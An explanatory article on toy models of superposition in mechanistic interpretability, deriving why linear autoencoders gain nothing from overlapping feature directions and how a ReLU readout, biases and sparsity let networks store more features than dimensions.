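# Toy models of superposition: reconstructing features through a ReLU versus computing with them

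## What are the toy autoencoders of superposition?

Toy models of superposition are small neural networks that researchers train on made-up data to find out how a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The best-known ones are autoencoders, which pass an input through a narrow middle layer and then output an estimate of that same input. The smallest has two inputs and one hidden dimension. The standard design comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard. They worked in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error that confirm some of the 2022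 paper's experimental findings.

### Features, directions and interference

For each input, a neural network layer with m neurons produces a list of m numbers, one per neuron, which is a point in m-dimensional space. Some neurons respond to only one recognisable thing. In an image classifier, for example, one neuron might fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Many other neurons, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic.

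A feature is one property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include mixtures like "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network discovered before any chemist did. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. A toy model avoids the difficulty because the experimenter specifies the features in advance, each as one coordinate of the synthetic input vector.

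The next assumption is that networks represent features as directions. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the layer's space, and when several features are active with strengths xᵢ, the layer holds the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out such a direction in one step. This is a hypothesis about real networks, and it is probably incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites findings from language models of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

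Now count. An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature has a perpendicular direction of length one, then the dot product of wᵢ with the layer's activation vector h gives back xᵢ exactly. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the same dot product gives

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ

The sum on the right is interference, the false signal that other active features produce in the readout of feature i. For example, five features could have directions of length one in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the readout of each other feature is the dot product of its direction with the active feature's direction. This is about 0.31 for the two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two, although all four features are zero.

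In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. This is easy to confuse with polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues give the example of a layer with two neurons, each representing one feature. If the layer is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and rotating back undoes the mixing. Their definition of superposition also requires that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. That seems right, because it is easy to fit a hundred overlapping directions in a plane, but they are of no use unless the feature values can be recovered.

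The features might be recoverable for two reasons. First, although only m directions in m dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. Second, many plausible features are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example, and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head. Only active features cause interference, so there is little of it when few are active at once. Work in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, had long since established that one can often recover a sparse vector from a projection into far fewer dimensions, which is not possible for a general vector.

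### Why researchers wanted a demonstration

Earlier interpretability work had proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues had found no case in which anyone had unambiguously shown it happening in a neural network. The question mattered because superposition would cause problems for a good deal of interpretability practice. If there is no superposition and features align with neurons, a list of a layer's neurons is also a list of its features. The team hoped that a complete list of features would one day help people argue that a model contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. With superposition, listing the neurons no longer gives that list. Even a simple check, such as measuring whether an activation vector points the same way as known examples of manipulative behaviour, can mislead, because unrelated features may overlap with the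 ones of interest.

It is hard to establish whether a real network uses superposition, because nobody knows what its true features are. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can inspect the weights to see which direction belongs to which feature and how much the directions overlap. Superposition is therefore what Elhage and colleagues call the "ground truth" of the model, rather than just a convenient interpretation of it. Other researchers have since tested their methods on the toy model for the same reason. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and tests it on this autoencoder, where the correct answer (one piece of the weight matrix per feature) is known beforehand.

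### The 2022 design

The synthetic data are based on three assumptions about the world: features are sparse, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. An input x is a vector of n features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, independently of the rest, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The team acknowledged that the uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice. S is the sparsity and 1 − S is the density. At S = 0, every feature is active on every input. At S = 0.99, with twenty features, about 82% of inputs are entirely zero, about 17% contain one active feature, and fewer than 2% contain two or more.

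The team compared two networks that differ in a single operation. Both begin with an m × n matrix W, with m smaller than n, which maps the input to the hidden layer, or bottleneck:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Both networks then estimate the features with the transpose of the same matrix, plus a bias vector b that has one entry per feature. The linear model stops there, and the ReLU output model applies one more function:

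linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU output model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The readout maps the bottleneck to the estimates. The readout is nonlinear in the ReLU model, but the hidden layer is linear in both models.

Reusing W in the readout makes clear which hidden direction belongs to a feature, since the network writes and reads the feature along the same direction. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not represent, which is the best constant guess and equals (1 − S)/2 for these data. A negative bias can also cancel small amounts of interference. The team included the ReLU because, they argued, features in a real network pass through an activation function whenever the network computes with them, so it "seems principled to include one at the end".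 They also said that this choice is critical to whether superposition occurs at all.

Training then minimises a weighted squared error over the inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a fixed weight on the error in that feature. A real task would make some features more useful than others, and these importances imitate that. The target is the input itself, so this is a reconstruction objective. The only obstacle to a perfect copy is that n numbers have to pass through m.

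### What training produced

The basic experiment has n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importance Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ. Importance falls by 30% with each feature, so an error on the first feature counts nearly 900 times as much as the same error on the last. The team trained a linear model and several ReLU output models, each of the latter on data with a different sparsity.

They then measured two things for every feature. The length ‖wᵢ‖ of its column is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if the network has dropped it. The quantity Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, measures how much the other features' directions overlap with it. This is 0 when the feature's direction is orthogonal to all the others. When it is 1 or more, the other features can jointly activate the feature's readout as strongly as the feature itself does.

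The linear model learned the same solution at every sparsity. It kept the five most important features, put them in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compression, similarly keeps the few directions that explain the most variation. The matrix WᵀW then looks like a 5 × 5 identity block with zeros everywhere else. A linear autoencoder of this kind provably cannot do better by overlapping its features.

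On dense data the ReLU model did the same. As sparsity rose, it began to represent a sixth feature, then more, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, while the most important ones initially kept their own. Early on, features shared dimensions in antipodal pairs, with two features stored as exactly opposite directions in one dimension. At high sparsity every feature that the network represented was in superposition, and it kept fitting in more. A larger version, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ, behaved in essentially the same way.

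With the same data and loss, the model holds five features without the final ReLU, max(0, z), and many more with it. Briefly, this is because the ReLU sets negative interference to zero before the loss is computed.

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions and still leave some out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same ReLU autoencoder with equally important features, distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but some features are still missing, from full representation, in which every feature is represented. The 2022 team tracked a single feature in a network with two features and one dimension. They varied the sparsity and the second feature's relative importance, and found that the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp,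 and the team described this as a phase change.

### Polygons, and a warning about them

With only two hidden dimensions, one can draw the columns of W as arrows. In a network with five features of varying importance, the two most important sit at right angles on dense data and the other three are missing. At 80% sparsity, four features form two antipodal pairs and the least important is missing. At 90%, all five are present and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

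Something similar happens in more dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and calculated for each feature the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. As sparsity rose and the space became more crowded, the scores clustered at particular fractions rather than falling smoothly. Each fraction corresponds to a regular figure: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. The features in the large networks had in effect split into small groups, each arranged as one of these figures in a subspace perpendicular to the others.

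The team wrote that the structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to the toy model. Later work supports this suspicion, at least for the exact shapes. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small polygons and polyhedra, and that correlated features can produce clusters and cycles. Shapes such as pentagons in the weights therefore depend on the loss and the data as well as on superposition.

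"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that neural networks use superposition in some regimes, but calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The researchers guessed that superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons that comes with it, would probably carry over. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps they saw during training. As indirect support, they noted that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer, which fits the toy model's prediction of more superposition among rarer features.

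Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI each reproduced parts of the experiments with their own code before publication. In an appended comment, Sachan made the important observation that the phase diagrams looked quite different when he changed the activation function.

That observation affects what the toy autoencoder can be evidence for. The experimenters chose a readout that sets negative numbers to zero, features that are never negative, and a loss that measures squared error on a copy of the input. Different choices might have produced less superposition, or a different kind. Copying an input is also an odd task for a neural network, because the network doesn't have to work out anything new about the input. Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, objected that the 2022 models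 "involve almost no computation", although the original work does include one network that has to output absolute values. Real networks store features in order to compute with them. This leaves open how much of the 2022 result comes from the readout and the reconstruction objective, and what changes when a network has to compute something new from its features.

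## Why does a linear autoencoder gain nothing from superposition?

A short exact formula for the average loss of the linear model, x′ = WᵀWx + b, shows that overlapping directions never lower the loss and, in one common setting, do not raise it either.

### Feature benefit and interference

The bias is easy to deal with. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show that a linear autoencoder with the best possible bias is equivalent to one without a bias that receives every input minus its mean. So write x̃ᵢ for feature i minus its mean. The error in the readout of feature i is then

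(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) x̃ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) x̃ⱼ

The first part is the fraction of the feature's own signal that the readout misses, and the second is interference from the other features. Now suppose that the features are independent and equally important, and that all have the same variance σ². When one squares the error and averages over inputs, the products of two different features drop out, because independent quantities with mean zero have an average product of zero. Adding up over all the features gives

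L = σ² [ Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ]

The first sum shrinks as more features get directions of length one, a gain that Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The second sum is the interference, which is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular. Both sums can be zero at once if there are at most m features, but with more than m there is a tradeoff between them.

The split goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), in which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied how networks without activation functions learn. They found that gradient descent lowers an energy with the same two parts. For each pattern in the data, the first part makes the weights into and out of the hidden layer grow together until their product matches the pattern's strength. The second part pushes the weights for different patterns towards perpendicular directions.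 Elhage and colleagues adapted this to a model that uses the same matrix to write to the hidden layer and read from it.

The pentagon of five features in a plane shows how the two sums trade off. When the arrows have length one, the feature benefit is complete and the first sum is zero, but the second is 7.5 (in units of σ²). Keeping two of the features at right angles and dropping the other three gives a total of only 3. Shortening the pentagon's arrows lowers its total, because interference falls quickly as they shrink. The total is lowest at a squared length of 2/5, where the first sum is 1.8 and the second is 1.2, which again add up to exactly 3.

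### Every subspace gives the same minimum

That tie holds in general. Let A be the n × n matrix WᵀW, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·wⱼ. The bracket in the loss is the sum of the squared entries of I − A, written ‖I − A‖², where I is the identity matrix.

A is symmetric, so it acts by stretching or shrinking along n perpendicular directions in the space of features, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are the stretching factors. None of them is negative, and at most m of them differ from zero, because everything passes through m hidden dimensions. For a symmetric matrix, the squared entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. Therefore

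‖I − A‖² = (1 − λ₁)² + … + (1 − λₘ)² + (n − m)

The last part, n − m, is the loss from the directions that the bottleneck discards, and no choice of W can reduce it. The rest is zero when λ₁ to λₘ all equal 1, which makes A the projection onto an m-dimensional subspace. The minimum loss is therefore n − m, and any m-dimensional subspace achieves it. If m of the feature axes span the subspace, the network stores those m features perfectly and drops the others. Tilting the subspace can give up to n features overlapping directions of nonzero length, but it doesn't change the loss.

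One can also see what happens to each feature. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so A² = A, and the i-th diagonal entry of this equation is

‖wᵢ‖² = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Substituting this into the loss gives an error of σ²(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) for feature i, so ‖wᵢ‖² is the share of the feature's variance that the network recovers. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared entries of an optimal linear W sum to m, so these shares also sum to m. A linear autoencoder with twenty features and five dimensions can therefore recover five features completely, a quarter of the variance of each of the twenty, or some mixture. Superposition spreads the recovered variance over more features without increasing the total.

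### Why sparsity makes no difference

Sparsity affects the loss only through the variance σ², which multiplies ‖I − A‖². For the 2022 data, with density p = 1 − S, the variance is p/3 − p²/4. That is about 0.083 on fully dense data and about 0.0033 at 99% sparsity. The loss is therefore 25 times smaller at 99% sparsity, but the same matrices minimise it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner reach the same conclusion for features that take positive and negative values symmetrically. They measure how far the network improves on an output of all zeros. In the linear case, the improvement is at most proportional to p times the number of hidden dimensions, and a network without superposition can achieve that much.

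A linear autoencoder gains nothing from superposition because its squared error depends on the data only through their means, variances and covariances. If a sparse data set and a dense one match in these statistics, a given linear autoencoder has the same error on both. It can miss other kinds of structure for the same reason. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes data with a hidden direction that the leading direction of the covariance does not reveal, and a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit fails to find it. Compressed sensing does exploit sparsity, but its recovery step is nonlinear.

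If some features are sparser than others, their variances differ. This changes how the features rank for the available dimensions, but it does not make room for more of them.

### Unequal importance and principal components

The 2022 experiment with twenty features gave them different importances, and this removes the tie. Two features in one dimension are enough to see why. An optimal W has the form (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ sets how the two features share the dimension. With importances I₁ and I₂ the loss is

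L = σ² (I₁ sin²θ + I₂ cos²θ)

If both importances are 1, the loss is σ² at every angle, so the network does equally well storing the first feature, the second, or both as an antipodal pair. If the second importance drops to 0.7, the loss is 0.7σ² at θ = 0, where the network stores only the first feature, and 0.85σ² at θ = −45°, where it stores both as an antipodal pair with equal lengths. The network now does best by giving the whole dimension to the more important feature.

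The general case works the same way. Let D be the diagonal matrix with positive entries √Iᵢ. The weighted loss is then σ²‖D − DA‖², where DA has rank at most m. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest such matrix to D keeps D's m largest entries and sets the others to zero. So the best A passes the m most important features through unchanged and drops the rest. In the tied model, perpendicular unit vectors represent the kept features. The solution is unique, apart from rotations of the hidden layer, as long as the last feature kept is strictly more important than the first one dropped. If the features also differ in variance, they are ranked by importance times variance.

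With twenty features, five dimensions and importances of 0.7ⁱ, a linear autoencoder can reduce its loss to about 17% of what it would incur by always outputting each feature's average. It can do this with five perpendicular directions, and no overlapping arrangement lowers the loss further without a nonlinear readout.

A linear autoencoder trained to minimize squared error performs principal component analysis (PCA). Baldi and Hornik proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989) that the squared error of a linear network with a narrow hidden layer has essentially one minimum, where the network projects its input onto the subspace of the leading principal components (the directions of greatest variation). The remaining error is the variance along the directions left out. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, where the error still decreases in some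 direction, so there are no bad local minima. Multiplying each feature by √Iᵢ turns importance into variance, so for independent features the principal components are the features in order of importance.

Baldi and Hornik assumed that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal directions, are all different. They considered this harmless because it holds in most practical situations and a slight perturbation of the data can always make it true. But it fails in a toy model with interchangeable features. Independent features with equal variance have the same variance in every direction of feature space, so every m-dimensional subspace is as good a principal subspace as any other. In their experiments with 400 equally important features, Elhage and colleagues noted that nothing distinguishes the feature axes from other directions when the data is dense,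 and the network represents "arbitrary directions" instead.

### Three features in two dimensions

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil worked through the smallest case by hand. It has three features and two dimensions. Each input has exactly one active feature, with value 1, and all three features are equally likely to be active. The readout is linear and has no bias.

Suppose first that the network gives two features a dimension each and drops the third. When either of the first two is active, the output matches the input exactly. When the third is active, the network outputs zeros and the squared error is 1. This happens on a third of the inputs, so the average loss is 1/3.

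The alternative is to point three arrows of length one at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If the readout multiplies every dot product by a scale r, the active feature reads as r and each of the other two reads as −r/2. The loss on every input is

(1 − r)² + 2 × (r/2)² = (1 − r)² + r²/2

At r = 1, where the active feature is reconstructed at full strength, the triangle's loss is 1/2, which is worse than the 1/3 from dropping one feature and representing the other two orthogonally. The triangle's loss is lowest at r = 2/3, where the active feature contributes 1/9 and the other two together contribute 2/9, for a total of 1/3. So the best triangle has the same loss as the orthogonal solution. With four features in three dimensions, the lowest loss for a regular tetrahedron is 1/4, at r = 3/4, and dropping one feature also gives 1/4.

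In the tied model, a readout scale of 2/3 corresponds to arrows with a squared length of 2/3. The two forces that Saxe and colleagues described cancel at this length. The feature benefit lengthens each arrow because it is shorter than 1, while interference from the other two arrows shortens it.

Linda and Phil suspected that, with one active feature at a time, every arrangement of directions that uses all the hidden dimensions gives the same loss, provided that the readout suits the arrangement, but they had no proof that they had checked. A proof follows quickly from Baldi and Hornik's formula for the best readout when the encoder is fixed. For these inputs, the encoder followed by that readout is a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace for every such arrangement, so the average loss is always (n − m)/n. The readout must adapt to each feature separately. Random directions with a single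 scale for all features do slightly worse, with a loss of about 0.908 instead of 0.900 for 100 features in 10 dimensions.

The triangle and the arrangement that drops one feature have equal loss only because the network has no bias. If exactly one of three features is active, their values always add up to 1, so they are not independent. Without a bias, this dependence doesn't affect the loss, because two different features are never active together and the average of xᵢxⱼ is zero. With a bias, the triangle can reconstruct the features perfectly. The tied model with a squared length of 2/3 outputs 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for the others, and a bias of 1/3 on every output corrects these to exactly 1, 0 and 0. Keeping two features on perpendicular axes and dropping the third still gives a loss of 2/9, even with the best bias. The equal loss in the bias-free case is therefore a fair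 illustration of the result for independent features, but it may not hold in a slightly different network.

### How far "never" goes

Elhage and colleagues write that interference makes it "never worthwhile" for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions. This is correct if it means that superposition never gives a strictly lower loss. A commenter on the LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* restates the claim as one that "is scoped to reconstruction loss", where superposition does not appear. In a note in the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues make the stronger claim that superposition is "never optimal" in a linear model. That is true when importances differ at the cut-off, but false when all the features are equally important, because the triangle and the pentagon then reach the minimum too.

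The stronger statement still holds if superposition requires accurate recovery, as in the definition by Shi and colleagues. At the linear optimum, the recovered shares of variance add up to m, so at most m independent features can have a share of 1, and only a few more can come close. The triangle recovers two thirds of the variance of each of its three features, and the pentagon recovers two fifths for each of its five. Under this definition, the triangle and pentagon have overlapping directions but no superposition, at least if the required accuracy is high.

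The looser sense matters when one looks at trained weights. For equally important, independent features, gradient descent on the average loss of the tied model changes W in proportion to W(I − WᵀW). Each such step adds to the rows of W only combinations of the rows that are already there. The m-dimensional subspace that they span therefore never changes during training. It is the one that the random initial weights happened to span, and training only adjusts the lengths and angles within it until WᵀW is a projection. The final feature directions are almost certain to overlap, although nothing in the loss rewarded the overlap. (Training on random batches adds some drift, which the loss does not correct either.)

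Linda and Phil saw something similar in practice. They trained bias-free linear autoencoders with separate encoding and decoding weights on three to five features and two hidden dimensions, five times for each setting. Under squared error, the embeddings varied widely between runs, and some features had almost the same embedding. They warn that random initialisation sometimes produces something that looks like superposition. In the tied model, the lengths of the embeddings help distinguish this from real superposition. If the linear model with twenty features and five dimensions had equal importances, the squared lengths would average 1/4 and the overlap measure Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² would average 3/4. A plot of the overlaps alone would look like heavy superposition, but most of the embeddings would be far too short for the model to reconstruct their features accurately.

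Separate encoding and decoding weights create another source of overlap. If the encoder applies an invertible linear map to the hidden layer and the decoder undoes it, the output stays the same. Plaut explains in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) that this is why the trained weights span the principal subspace but do not match the principal components. Even a network that keeps exactly m features may therefore store them in directions that are not orthogonal. Kunin and colleagues proved that a penalty on the squared size of both weight matrices removes this freedom and makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder wherever the gradient vanishes. Elhage and colleagues built the same constraint into their model, which, together with the unequal importances, explains why their linear baseline showed so little overlap.

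The result depends on three assumptions. First, the features have to be uncorrelated. If they are correlated, a linear readout can use one feature to help estimate another, and Prieto and colleagues argue that PCA itself can then count as a form of superposition. Second, the loss has to be the squared error over all outputs, including those of inactive features, since a different power or a loss on selected outputs would change how much interference adds to the loss. Third, the readout has to be linear. With a linear readout and squared error, a false signal of −0.5 in an inactive feature adds as much to the loss as one of +0.5, although no feature in the 2022 data is ever negative.

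## What does the ReLU on the output do?

A ReLU on the readout changes a false signal of −0.5 to 0, the correct output for an inactive feature, but leaves a false signal of +0.5 unchanged. The network can therefore hold extra features with little added error if their directions produce mostly negative interference. A negative bias can remove some of the positive interference too.

### Inputs with one active feature

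To analyse the loss, Elhage and colleagues sorted the inputs by how many features are active. If each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, the average loss is

L = Sⁿ L₀ + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p² Sⁿ⁻² L₂ + …

Here Lₖ is the loss when k features are active, averaged over their values and summed over every choice of k features. When features are very sparse, p is small, so the first two terms dominate.

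If no feature is active, output i is just ReLU(bᵢ), so L₀ only penalises positive biases. Now suppose that feature i alone is active, with value x. Output i is ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ), which should equal x. Every other output j is ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)x + bⱼ), which should be zero. If the features are equally important, then

L₁ = Σᵢ avg[(x − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))²] + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ avg[ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)x + bⱼ)²]

where avg is the average over x. These are the feature benefit and the interference again. In the linear model, each pair of features added its squared dot product to the loss, whatever the sign. Here a pair adds nothing as long as (wᵢ·wⱼ)x + bⱼ is zero or less. With no bias, that is true of any two arrows at a right angle or wider. With a negative bias, it is also true of arrows whose dot product is slightly positive. The disadvantage of a negative bias is that it lowers the output of the active feature as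 well. Longer arrows can make up for this, although they also increase the interference.

If the vectors for all represented features have length one and the biases are zero, only the interference sum remains to be minimised, which amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. This helps explain why regular figures such as triangles and pentagons appeared in the trained weights.

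In m dimensions, at most 2m feature vectors can avoid positive interference, meaning that no two have a positive dot product. A network can reach this limit by placing a pair of opposite vectors on each of m perpendicular axes. It then needs no bias and recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value. The limit is probably one reason why the networks trained by Elhage and colleagues kept to half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity. With more than 2m features, some interference has to be positive, and in their sparsest models positive interference and negative biases did appear together.

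### The pentagon, worked through

Five features in two dimensions exceed that limit, so the pentagon needs a bias. Let all five arrows have the same squared length s² and all five outputs the same bias b. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. Its own output should be 1, so s² + b = 1. Its two neighbours are 72° away, and their outputs should be 0 after the ReLU, so s² cos 72° + b ≤ 0. Setting the left side to exactly 0 gives s² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. These values produce the following outputs.

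| Feature | Before the bias | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The active one | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| Two neighbours, 72° away | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| Two others, 144° away | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The network recovers all five values exactly from two numbers. The bias cancels the positive interference on the active feature's two neighbours, and the ReLU sets the negative outputs for the other two features to zero.

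Without the ReLU, the same weights leave the last two outputs at −1.618, so the squared error is 2 × 1.618², or about 5.24. That is worse than outputting all zeros, which has an error of 1, and the best linear readout of a pentagon without a bias has an error of 0.6. The same weights have no error with the ReLU, so it matters a great deal whether a ReLU readout is a fair assumption.

However, the recovery is exact only when the feature's value is 1. An active feature with value x is reconstructed as 1.447x − 0.447, which is too low for every x below 1, and the ReLU sets it to zero when x is below 0.309. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the 2022 data, the average squared error is 0.032. With arrows of length one and no bias, the model reconstructs the active feature correctly at every value, but interference between neighbours gets through and the error is 0.064. An intermediate choice,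 with a squared length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.2, lowers the error to about 0.018. When Elhage and colleagues trained a pentagon on features that were active 5% of the time, they likewise found slightly negative biases and arrow lengths that had adjusted to compensate.

### Two active features

The weights that were exact for one active feature fail when two features of the pentagon that are 144° apart both have value 1. Each of their outputs receives 1.447 from its own feature, −1.171 from the other and −0.447 from the bias. The total is −0.171, so the ReLU sets both outputs to zero. The inactive feature between them is 72° from each, so its output receives 0.447 from each and −0.447 from the bias, which leaves 0.447 instead of zero.

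A more sophisticated readout could not fix this. The two arrows add up to an arrow that points along the feature between them, with 0.618 of its length, so the hidden layer holds the same two numbers as it would if the middle feature alone were active with value 0.618. When features are sparse, a single active feature is the better guess.

Two neighbouring features interfere less with each other when both are active. Their outputs are both 1.447 instead of 1, and the other three outputs are correctly zero. Of the ten possible pairs in a pentagon, five are neighbours and five are 144° apart.

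How much these failures matter depends on how often they happen. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs are empty, 20% have one active feature and just over 2% have two or more. For features that are always 0 or 1, the pentagon's average loss is then about 0.03, compared with about 0.14 for storing two features perfectly and always outputting the average value of each of the other three. If each feature is active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more active features and the pentagon no longer has an advantage.

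The antipodal pair makes the effect of sparsity easy to calculate. Shi and colleagues take two independent features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store both in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If neither or only one is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, they cancel, h is 0 and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error for each feature is p². Since the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), the share of the variance that the readout explains is

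R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 95% when p is 0.05 and 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance at every p. A researcher who tested this network with a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to the hidden layer) could therefore wrongly conclude that it stores the features poorly.

The ReLU readout improves on storing one feature only when p is small enough. Shi and colleagues compare the pair's total error, 2p², with the error p of a network that stores one feature and outputs 0 for the other, so the pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half. But a network with a bias can output the missing feature's average instead, which lowers its error to p(1 − p). The pair then has the lower error only when p is below one third. At one third, the ReLU readout explains half of the variance, the same as the linear readout.

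A similar comparison shows that some superposition always reduces the error when features are sparse enough, independent and equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* starts with a network that stores m features at right angles, then adds one more feature opposite an existing one. Storing the new feature removes an error proportional to p and adds an error proportional to p², because the pair fails only when both features are active.

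### Which combinations can the filter recover?

Larger networks hold many features at once, and usually more than one is active. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) worked out when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for every active feature and zero for the rest, given features that are either 0 or 1. This task is easier than reconstruction because the output only has to identify the active features, and no active feature can be so weak that the bias reduces its output to zero.

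In one of their settings, each feature is active independently with probability p. Take arrows of length one, and set each bias to −1/2 minus the average interference that the feature receives. Before the ReLU, output i is then

(xᵢ − 1/2) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(xⱼ − p)

The first part is +1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one. The sum is noise with an average of zero. If the noise is smaller than 1/2 in every output, the ReLU leaves the active features positive and sets the inactive ones to zero. Doubling the result brings the active ones back to about 1.

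If the arrows are spread evenly over the m dimensions, the noise in each output has a variance of at most about k/m, where k = pn is the average number of active features. The noise has to stay small in all n outputs at once, which lowers the limit on k by a factor of about log n. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout succeeds with high probability if k is well below m/log n and no two arrows overlap much, so the number of active features can grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions.

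They also asked for a readout that works for every combination of up to k active features, including the most unfortunate ones. Here there is an exact test. To keep feature i at zero when it is inactive, the bias has to cancel its k largest positive dot products with other features. When feature i is active, its own signal has to survive both that bias and the k − 1 most negative dot products. A suitable bias therefore exists if and only if, for every feature,

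(sum of the k largest positive dot products) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative ones, without their signs) < ‖wᵢ‖²

For the pentagon with arrows of length one, the left side is 0.309 when k = 1, which passes. When k = 2 it is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.43, which fails, and no choice of bias can help. Three arrows at 120° pass for k = 2, because all their dot products are −1/2 and the left side is 1/2. When two features are active, the readout gives 1/2 for each of them and 0 for the third, so it identifies the right two but halves their values. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

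In large networks, the guarantee for every combination of active features is much weaker than the one for typical combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study equiangular tight frames, which are sets of evenly spread arrows whose dot products all have the same size. That size is roughly 1/√m when the number of features n is much larger than the number of dimensions m. In the worst case, the interference from all the active features has the same sign and adds up, so the guarantee covers only about √m active features. For arrows with random entries, they prove a slightly weaker guarantee of about √(m/log n).

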